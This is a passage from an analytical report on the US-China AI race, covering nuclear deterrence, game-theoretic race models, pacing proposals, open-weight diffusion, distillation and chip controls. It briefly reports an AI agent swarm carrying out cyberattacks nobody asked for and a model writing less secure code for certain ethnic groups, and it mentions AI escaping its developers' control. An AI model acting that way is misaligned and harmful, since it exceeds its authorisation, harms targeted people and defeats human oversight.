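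A defence would not have to be perfect, however, if a first strike had already destroyed most of the missiles. If it stopped 90% of the warheads left over in the earlier example, the chance that none of the 200 reached its target would rise from 13% to 82%. Even so, few leaders would accept nearly one chance in five of losing a city. States can also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would deliver a warhead by sea, and Fearon attributes such projects partly to Russia's worries about American missile defence.

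Cyberattacks on command systems could be the most serious threat, because AI is already good at finding flaws in software. America's nuclear command and communications network has more than 150 systems. An intruder might blind early-warning sensors or prevent an order from reaching the forces. Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the weapons themselves are not connected to networks, but they see the systems that transmit launch orders as a possible weak point.

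The attacker's main difficulty is that it cannot rehearse. A test on the real network might look like the start of a nuclear war, and a simulation's accuracy is limited by the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system. Maintaining secret access to the network for months also risks discovery. The defender can isolate its networks from the internet, run several networks on different software, and give its forces printed codes. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

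Even a successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to trigger retaliation if an attack had wiped out its leadership. But arrangements like these weaken central control, which raises the risk of a launch by mistake.

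### Cheap weapons and fast science

Pimpale replies that overcoming these obstacles is physically possible but has so far been too expensive. His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to neutralise each dollar of the other side's weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the leader could outbuild the rival.

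In that example the interceptor becomes 100 times cheaper. But Pimpale forecasts that AI could reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down only to $1 million, the same as the missile. Cheap decoys could then give the attacker the advantage again.

A tenfold reduction would require more than automating desk work. Pimpale finds from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, that production and other direct costs make up 31% to 51% of their spending. Research and administration make up the rest, so even if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. Components and manufacturing would also have to become much cheaper. Pimpale argues that they could, since a star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its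 parts may cost only a few thousand.

The trailing nation's costs would also have to stay high. A country a few months behind would have cheap AI labour of its own, so the argument applies only if the leader has become many times more capable. IAPS also considers the size of the gap decisive, rather than when one side reaches superintelligence, and says dozens of warheads might survive even if the attacker were superintelligent.

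Speed could be a greater danger than cost. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observes that military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their deterrents, and warns that automated military research could end this. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the Columbia class, America's next ballistic-missile submarine. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century.

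In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, and the last of the twelve planned submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol.

Even after a scientific breakthrough, the leader would still have to build a network of sensors and place it across the oceans. Rivals would probably notice this work, and they can move submarines or build decoys much faster than they can design a new fleet. A breakthrough in analysing intelligence that the leader already collects would be harder to detect. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that such a breakthrough could create a dangerous period if AI improved faster than rivals could adapt.

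Whether a leader would use such a window is uncertain. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon, when nobody could test its results without starting a war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Pimpale suggests that future restraint may be weaker, because accurate low-yield weapons could reduce the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. That estimate assumes that almost nothing survives to retaliate.

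A strategic monopoly therefore looks unlikely against a large nuclear power that has time to respond. It is more plausible if the gap is very large and opens within a few years, or if the rival has a small arsenal with few ways to deliver it.

### Invention and adoption

Outside nuclear competition, the country with the best AI may not gain the most from it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies shift power mainly toward the countries that use them most widely. In his account, the United States became the leading economic power around 1900 by spreading mechanised production across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary engineers, even though Germany was ahead in chemicals.

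Michael Horowitz makes the related argument in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a military's capacity to adopt an innovation depends on what the innovation costs and how much the military must reorganise to use it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made the same point to Pruet and colleagues by comparing a military unable to absorb AI to a person at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

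The owners of early electrified factories used electricity as a direct substitute for a central source of mechanical power, and Pruet and colleagues suggest that today's users of AI may be at a similar stage. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis of AI's likely economic winners concludes that the United States and China will not necessarily benefit most, although they lead in frontier models. If leading in frontier models does not determine who benefits most, that would suit China's emphasis on deployment.

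The usual reply is that AI, unlike electricity, can do some of the work of its own adoption. AI systems could rewrite old software, redesign production lines and train staff. Much of the extra cost of military equipment comes from documentation and security rules, which Pimpale expects AI to handle. He adds that the government would have to clear an AI system for secret work only once and could then run any number of copies, whereas each new human employee needs a separate clearance.

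Other parts of adoption would remain slow. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, exercises and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and keep information to themselves. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to introduce, with six years for design and paperwork and four for construction and training. If AI made the design and paperwork ten times as fast, introducing the weapon would still take 4.6 years.

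AI could thus halve the time but not eliminate it, and most of the remaining time would go to construction. Fearon suspects that the most important military benefit of AGI may go to whichever country uses it to make its defence industry radically more productive, a contest in which China would benefit from its industrial base.

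## How does the size of the gap change the way both sides race?

A nation with a lead in AI can keep developing it at full speed. It can give up some of its lead for safety, by testing its systems for longer before it builds stronger ones. Or it can try to slow its rival, for example with export controls. The nation behind can put more money, chips and people into AI. If it has none to spare, it can save time by cutting safety work. It can also stop trying to be first and concentrate on using what others invent.

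Each side's best choice depends on what the other does and on how far apart they are. Safety complicates the contest because an accident on either side, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control, could harm both. Neither side can therefore protect itself just by being careful.

### A model of safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work builds on. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Capability and safety share one scale, so a team whose capability is 0.1 below the leader's can overtake by setting its safety level slightly more than 0.1 below the leader's.

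A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team does not mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose that both sides know the gap in capability, Δ. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These two amounts are equal when

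s = Δ/e.

If the leader were any safer than this, the follower would do better by skimping on safety to overtake it. The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/e, or at 1 if the gap is at least e. The results for an enmity of 0.5 are as follows.

| | Narrow gap (0.1) | Wide gap (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety level | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of disaster | 80% | 20% |
| Follower's payoff from overtaking | just under 0.1 | just under 0.4 |
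| Follower's payoff from letting the leader win | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The leader wins in both cases, but it has to take enormous risks when the gap is narrow. If it raised its safety level to 0.5, the follower could win with a level just below 0.4, which would be better for the follower than the 0.25 it would get by losing. With a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

Only the follower's enmity matters in this calculation. If the follower hated losing twice as much (e = 1), the leader could maintain only half as much safety at either gap.

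The model does not specify how many months a given amount of safety work would delay progress. A lead of three to nine months is wide if safety work means a few weeks of extra testing, but it may be narrow if safety work means developing new training methods.

The number of competitors also affects the risk. When enmity and the range of possible capabilities are both 1, and every team knows all the teams' capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. American companies race one another as well as China, so a comfortable national lead does not necessarily give any one company room to slow down.

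### What each side knows

Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25% if neither team knows even its own capability, 50% if each knows only its own, and 52% if both know both. Teams that discover they are close together cut safety to stay ahead. But knowing each other's capabilities can also lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.75, it falls from 67% when each team knows only its own capability to 52% when both know both.

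These results depend on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, therefore made the outcome a matter of probability. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. Decisiveness resembles the exponent r in Tullock's contest formula, but it applies to differences in strength, not ratios.

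More decisive races, in which luck plays a smaller part, are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether states are better off knowing their rivals' capabilities. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the danger from learning they are close outweighs the benefit of learning they are far apart only when decisiveness is high. In other races, it is safer for both sides to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. The earlier warning about information therefore applies mainly to highly decisive races.

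The Manhattan Project shows what can happen when a country doesn't know how far behind its rival is. Fear of a German bomb helped persuade the United States to hurry, even though some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Germany turned out not to be close to building one. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. Today, tests on which American and Chinese models all score near the maximum could have a similar effect by making the race look closer than it is.

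Emery-Xu and colleagues also allowed the losing state to affect the chance of disaster. The greater its influence, the more dangerous the race, because each state then benefits less from its own caution. The assumption seems realistic for AI, since the less capable system, whether Chinese or American, could still cause a global accident.

### Followers that cut corners

In the 2013 model, widening the gap never makes the race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different conclusion. It models a race that unfolds over time, in which each state's technical knowledge grows partly by chance, so the follower may catch up. In every period a state can wait, deploy a safer but weaker version of the technology, or deploy a stronger version that it understands less well.

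If enmity is moderate, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A wide gap is then safer than a close race. But if enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on the risky technology, and the leader may take more risks in response. In that case, the danger falls if the follower catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to risk disqualification, and those far behind accept defeat, but a runner slightly too far back to win fairly may be tempted to cheat.

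The result differs from the 2013 model's because here the follower can deploy something dangerous. In the 2013 model, the leader always wins and only the winner's safety matters, so a desperate follower does harm only by putting pressure on the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links falling behind with unsafe choices. In that experiment's game, two players who always choose safety earn 59 each, while a player who always chooses the unsafe option against a safe rival earns 121.6 if no disaster occurs. Safety is therefore the better reply to a safe rival only if the chance of disaster exceeds about 51%, which is much more risk than most people would knowingly accept in a real technology.

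Better safety techniques do not always reduce risk. Stafford and colleagues found that making a risky version of a technology somewhat safer can tempt states to deploy it instead of the weaker version they would otherwise have chosen. Further improvements reduce the total risk only once the technology is already fairly safe.

China's models are close enough to American ones to make it a capable follower, but its much smaller stock of chips would make it harder for a sprint to succeed. Whether it would gamble depends on how badly its leaders want to avoid coming second. Their emphasis on deployment suggests they are less desperate than the American race narrative implies, but that could change if they came to expect the United States to gain a decisive advantage.

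### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

These models predict how much safety a racing state will give up, while RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines whether states will race at all. In its model, two equal countries each choose between a careful baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the risk of catastrophe.

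A country that accelerates while its rival stays careful gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first, and loses c. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the gain is 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table gives the payoffs for a low and a high cost of risk.

| Choices | Payoffs when c = 10 | Payoffs when c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for the accelerator, 30 for the other | 50 for the accelerator, 10 for the other |
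| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With a cost of 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. With a cost of 30, the race becomes a coordination game with two stable outcomes. Mutual caution is stable because neither country wants to accelerate if the other stays careful. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that switched to caution would still bear the risk its rival creates and would probably come second.

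Unilateral caution is so unattractive because of the questionable assumption that a single accelerating country produces the entire risk. If a second accelerating country added to the risk, a country might prefer to stay careful even while its rival raced. The size of the reward for being first matters just as much. Distillation and open weights let the loser share in the winner's gains, which raises B and weakens the incentive to race.

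The model treats the two countries as equals, but a gap is simple to add. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of being first if both are careful, and could raise it to 95% by accelerating alone. At the payoffs above, that increase would be worth 4. If the follower could raise its chance from 10% to 20% by accelerating alone, its gain would be 8. Neither gain outweighs the loss of 10 from accelerating, so a wide gap can make caution stable where a close race would not. But if the follower thought coming second would be ruinous, and put the difference between first and second place at 200, its gain would be 20 and it would accelerate. Stafford and colleagues likewise found that hostile followers are dangerous even when they are behind.

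Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. AI brings benefits along the way, so countries have something to lose before the race ends. They can agree to be careful and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats. In an example with the payoffs above and a cost of 10, each round without AGI brings a country 5 if both are careful, 4 if both accelerate and 8 if it accelerates alone. The threat keeps both careful if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round. If the chance is 50%, each would rather cheat, because there may be no later rounds in which to be punished. Cooperation is therefore easiest while AGI seems distant, which is also when governments are least likely to think they need it. It also requires some way to detect cheating.

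### When sabotage is the equilibrium

RAND has also published a bleaker model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which treats the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. In the one-shot game, mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

Sabotage is a dominant strategy only if a country does better by sabotaging a cooperative rival than by cooperating with it. That depends on how much the country cares about its position relative to the rival.

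| What happens | Country's own growth | Own growth minus half the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| It sabotages a cooperative rival | 4% | 3.5 |
| Both cooperate | 5% | 2.5 |
| Both sabotage | 2% | 1 |
| The rival sabotages it and it does not respond | 1% | −1 |

A country that cares only about its own growth would cooperate with a cooperative rival, because it would grow by 5% rather than 4%. If it also dislikes its rival's growth, even half as strongly as it likes its own, sabotage is better whatever the rival does. Only the countries' attitudes have changed, not the growth rates. The real-world consequences of sabotage, such as retaliation or war, could make cooperation the better choice again.

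Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and destabilising "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each addition makes the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeated play could sustain restraint. The two results are compatible because repetition helps only if the victim of a broken agreement can still punish the cheat, and a wonder weapon might take that ability away. Cooperation, in the form of support for nonproliferation, could return in Root's model once it includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

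### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) summarises their reasoning that a race maximises the threats of war between great powers and of losing control over AI, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. In their view, states race because they expect superintelligence to be powerful enough to decide the contest between them, but that same power would alarm rivals and make the technology hard to control.

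In terms of RAND's model, Katzke and Futerman argue that the reward for being first and the cost of racing rise together. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent, which they acknowledge is a limitation. A link between them would end the race only if the cost grew faster than the reward. If both doubled, the gain from accelerating would be 40 and the cost 20, and the countries would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. The cost might grow faster, since extinction would cancel any benefit of winning, but a government that thought catastrophe unlikely could reasonably disagree.

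Others reach similar conclusions. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint on frontier AI the rational choice for each state. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts that a classic nuclear arms race is a prisoner's dilemma but denies that the AI race is one.

Even if they are right, restraint requires a lot of trust. In the version of RAND's model with a cost of 30, let q be the probability that the rival stays careful. Being careful is worth 60q + 10(1 − q) and accelerating is worth 50q + 30(1 − q), so being careful is better only if q is more than two-thirds. Two governments that both wanted restraint could therefore still race if each thought there was a 40% chance that the other would race.

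### Widen the lead, keep it or spend it?

By September 2026 this had become a practical dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI's growing role in building its successors had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democracies would then coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

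The plan is limited because, without a global agreement, developers in democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei described the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down as "absolutely correct".

Amodei's limit matches the worst case in the 2013 model, in which enmity is 1 and the leader's safety level equals the gap, so the leader can spend exactly its lead on safety. When enmity is 0.5, it can spend twice as much, because the follower would not take the risks needed to overtake it. A rule that lets the United States spend only its lead therefore rests on the assumption that Chinese developers would accept almost any risk to win.

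The lead may also be too small for what Amodei wants to do with it. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but American models are only about three to nine months ahead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If each month of American delay set China back half a month, American companies could delay for a year before using up a six-month lead.

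The other is compute. Parrack argues that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall, and that its advantage in chips will matter more as AI does more of the research. The argument would weaken if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1% to 2%, compared with a tenfold lead in compute. That estimate is a better argument for safety rules than for a year-long slowdown, which would cost far more.

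Some critics object to giving up any of the lead. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticizes the plan from the other direction. He agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. In his view, a lead matters only if it lasts beyond the next model release and changes what one side can do to the other, for example by allowing a cyberattack that the victim cannot detect or repair. This objection is strong because the case for limiting the slowdown depends on a Chinese lead of a few months being militarily decisive, and the obstacles to a disarming strike make that doubtful.

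Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. This objection is less convincing. In the passage he quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that China could dominate democracies militarily if it avoided that risk. These are alternative outcomes, and a government could reasonably fear both.

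Widening the lead by slowing China could reduce safety if it made China more hostile. In the 2013 model, a leader with a gap of 0.4 and a follower with an enmity of 0.5 can maintain a safety level of 0.8. If the leader widened the gap to 0.5 but raised the follower's enmity to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall to about 0.63. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He argues that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal in which the United States gives up throttling in exchange for pacing.

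In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that slower AGI development may not be safer, because accelerating it could bring clarity and so make relations between states more stable. Emery-Xu and colleagues lend this some support, finding that states usually race less dangerously when they know where they stand in the race. But acceleration would also give governments less time to act on what they learn, and they might learn that one side has fallen far behind.

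*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. In RAND's model, this would raise B, the payoff from coming second, so a country would have less reason to cut safety to avoid second place.

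## What can a trailing nation do short of an attack?

Coming second harms a country less if it can copy the leader's discoveries, use AI well at home or protect itself from the leader's weapons. China has tried most of these, along with more hostile measures such as restricting mineral exports.

### Fast following and adoption

A fast follower lets the leader pay to find out what works, then does the same thing more cheaply. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up. The developer can find better algorithms and data faster than its rivals, copy their innovations, or train on the outputs of their models. Epoch AI thinks the developer would have a chance of overtaking its rivals only by doing better research of its own.

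Chinese developers do all of these. Chan, the Brookings Institution researcher who testified to a House committee in April 2026, credits them with genuine innovations, such as a DeepSeek design that reduces the computing needed to process long texts. Chinese developers have to be economical because they have less to spend. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

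The leader can respond by publishing less, but rivals can still tell from a successful product that a method exists, even if its developer keeps the details secret. A trailing nation that follows the leader's work therefore tends to stay some number of months behind, and that gap would matter more if progress accelerated.

A trailing nation can try to get more out of models that are good enough by adopting them widely, though this does nothing to close the gap in models. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers want to improve a wide range of industries and services with AI rather than reach AGI. The government's "AI Plus" initiative promotes its use in manufacturing, healthcare, education and public administration. Robots are a particular priority, and the Chinese company Unitree reported making over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The United States can do little about this except adopt AI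 faster or limit China's access to the chips it needs to run its models.

### Giving models away

A country can also try to spread its models abroad. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models. They quote an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

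American companies have adopted these models on a large scale. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in a customer-support assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day. Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to figures that the investment firm Sequoia Capital quotes in *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

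The free models earn Chinese developers little directly. The House investigators found that Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any of them. The larger effect may be on American revenue. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) argued that the free models undercut the market for American AI services and reduce American leverage as a supplier. If so, they weaken the loop in which the best model attracts the most customers, whose payments fund its successor.

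Chinese models give Beijing less hold over users than the chairmen's comparison with Huawei suggests. The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei's cheap telecommunications equipment, which spread through American networks before Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment. But a downloaded model keeps working without its developer, and Airbnb runs Qwen on American infrastructure. Beijing could withhold future models, and has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones, but the chairmen themselves say that switching to another model can take months of work rather than years.

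Hidden behaviour is a better reason for concern. Lohn cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uyghurs.

Open weights also help China's rivals. The American company Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its own model, according to Sequoia. Publishing models also becomes riskier as they become more dangerous. The chairmen report that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as an American model that its developer had, five months earlier, judged too dangerous for general release. Anyone can download such a model and use it against Chinese targets too.

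The United States is responding partly by competing. A bill that Congress advanced in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it a large number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the stronger model can write practice material, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, remove errors from training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at a problem. None of this requires access to the stronger model's weights, so securing the weights doesn't prevent it.

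In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert assumes that each exchange produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. That assumption gives the following token totals for each company.

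| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |

CNAS compares the total with the estimated 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and concludes that even a third of the total would be orders of magnitude larger. But the three companies' shares were far from equal. MiniMax's share was 20 to 50 times the size of R1's dataset. DeepSeek's was smaller than that dataset, so Lambert expected the data from Claude to make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model.

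In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made wider allegations in a joint cybersecurity advisory, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

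It is easier to establish that distillation happens than how far it closes the gap. A researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other companies' models, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that training on another model's answers mostly gives a new model its starting point. On this account, the largest gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Lambert adds that the model must make those attempts itself, which takes a lot of the developer's own compute. CNAS replies that a model with a better starting point solves more of the problems and so learns more from them, and that American models can grade its attempts.

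CNAS also argues that well-run companies in a fierce market would not go to such trouble unless distillation helped them. This is reasonable, but it shows only that distillation is worth its cost, which is low compared with buying chips. A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chan told Congress that distillation does not fully explain China's progress. Distillation probably shortens China's lag, but nobody outside the companies can measure by how much.

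China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless in September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as common practice, said American companies had distilled many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The Thinking Machines case supports the ministry's claim about American companies, though a company that uses a published Chinese model doesn't need fraudulent accounts.

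The evidence that Chinese companies trained on the outputs of American models is strong, since several American developers have reported it from their own records, but those developers are also competitors with an interest in restrictions. The evidence of a state role is much weaker. The three agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a hedged claim of awareness, not of direction. It is also uncertain, according to Lohn's testimony, whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would let the government punish it.

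American developers can look for suspicious accounts and share what they find. The agencies also advise them to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, but any customer they suspected by mistake would then get worse answers. Lambert thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop completely as long as companies sell access to their best models. If they stopped selling access, they would lose revenue that helps keep them ahead.

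### Theft and the motive to attack

Stealing a model's weights would give a trailing nation the whole model at once. Lohn told the commission that China had limited reasons to steal weights until recently, but that those reasons are growing. The best models now offer an advantage in cyber operations. Anthropic had also kept its Mythos model off general sale, so China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do.

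Public evidence of theft mostly concerns secrets other than model weights. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The September allegations concern model outputs. China has also recruited foreign-trained researchers through its Thousand Talents programme.

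Stolen weights would close the gap in models only until the leader's next release. China would have to run the model on its own chips, and with a seventh of America's compute, it could run about a seventh as many copies. That matters a great deal if AI is doing the research. Knowing how the leader trains its models would be useful for longer. This knowledge has been hard to steal because much of it exists only in engineers' heads, but Lohn expects that to change as companies write down more of their procedures for AI systems to use.

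For the leader, theft is costly. It strengthens a rival's cyber forces and uses up the margin that the leader might have spent on safety. But it also weakens the rival's motive to attack. Let L be the harm that a trailing government expects if it falls permanently behind, p the chance that it can keep up by copying or stealing, and K the cost of an attack, including retaliation. Even an attack that was certain to succeed would be worthwhile only if

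(1 − p)L > K.

Suppose L is 100 and K is 40. If the trailing nation has a 70% chance of keeping up, its expected loss from holding back is 30, which is less than K, so it has no reason to attack. If better security at the leading developers cuts that chance to 20%, the expected loss rises to 80, which is more than K, and an attack becomes attractive.

Security at American laboratories could have the same effect. If the trailing government's spies can no longer see inside them, it may assume that the gap is wider than it is. If it expects the laboratories to become impenetrable within a year, it also has a reason to act before then. Keeping the best models off the market adds to the problem, because the trailing nation then can't distil or even test them.

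The leader still has good reason to secure its models. It cannot control what a thief does with a model, and other states or criminals could steal it too. Good security also makes covert sabotage harder, which lowers the chance that an attack would work. The formula leaves out this effect. But a leader that seals off its laboratories should expect its rival to become more fearful and to consider the remaining options more seriously.

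### Chip controls as response and cause

The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It also blocked the Dutch company ASML from selling China the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and which no other company makes. In October 2022 and 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools. Both administrations were responding to China's progress and trying to preserve an American lead, and their controls are now one reason the compute gap is so wide.

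The export controls have also encouraged the conduct that Washington complains about. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, because a Chinese developer can buy an American model's answers more easily than it can smuggle tens of thousands of chips. Each new workaround then gives Washington another argument for tightening the controls.

Chan thinks the controls have slowed China's AI development in the short term but may speed up its chip industry in the long term. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had 41%. Chinese factories still have to use older lithography machines, so more of their chips are defective and each costs more to make. But Huawei and its partners aim to increase output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced lithography machine,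 though commercial use is probably years away.

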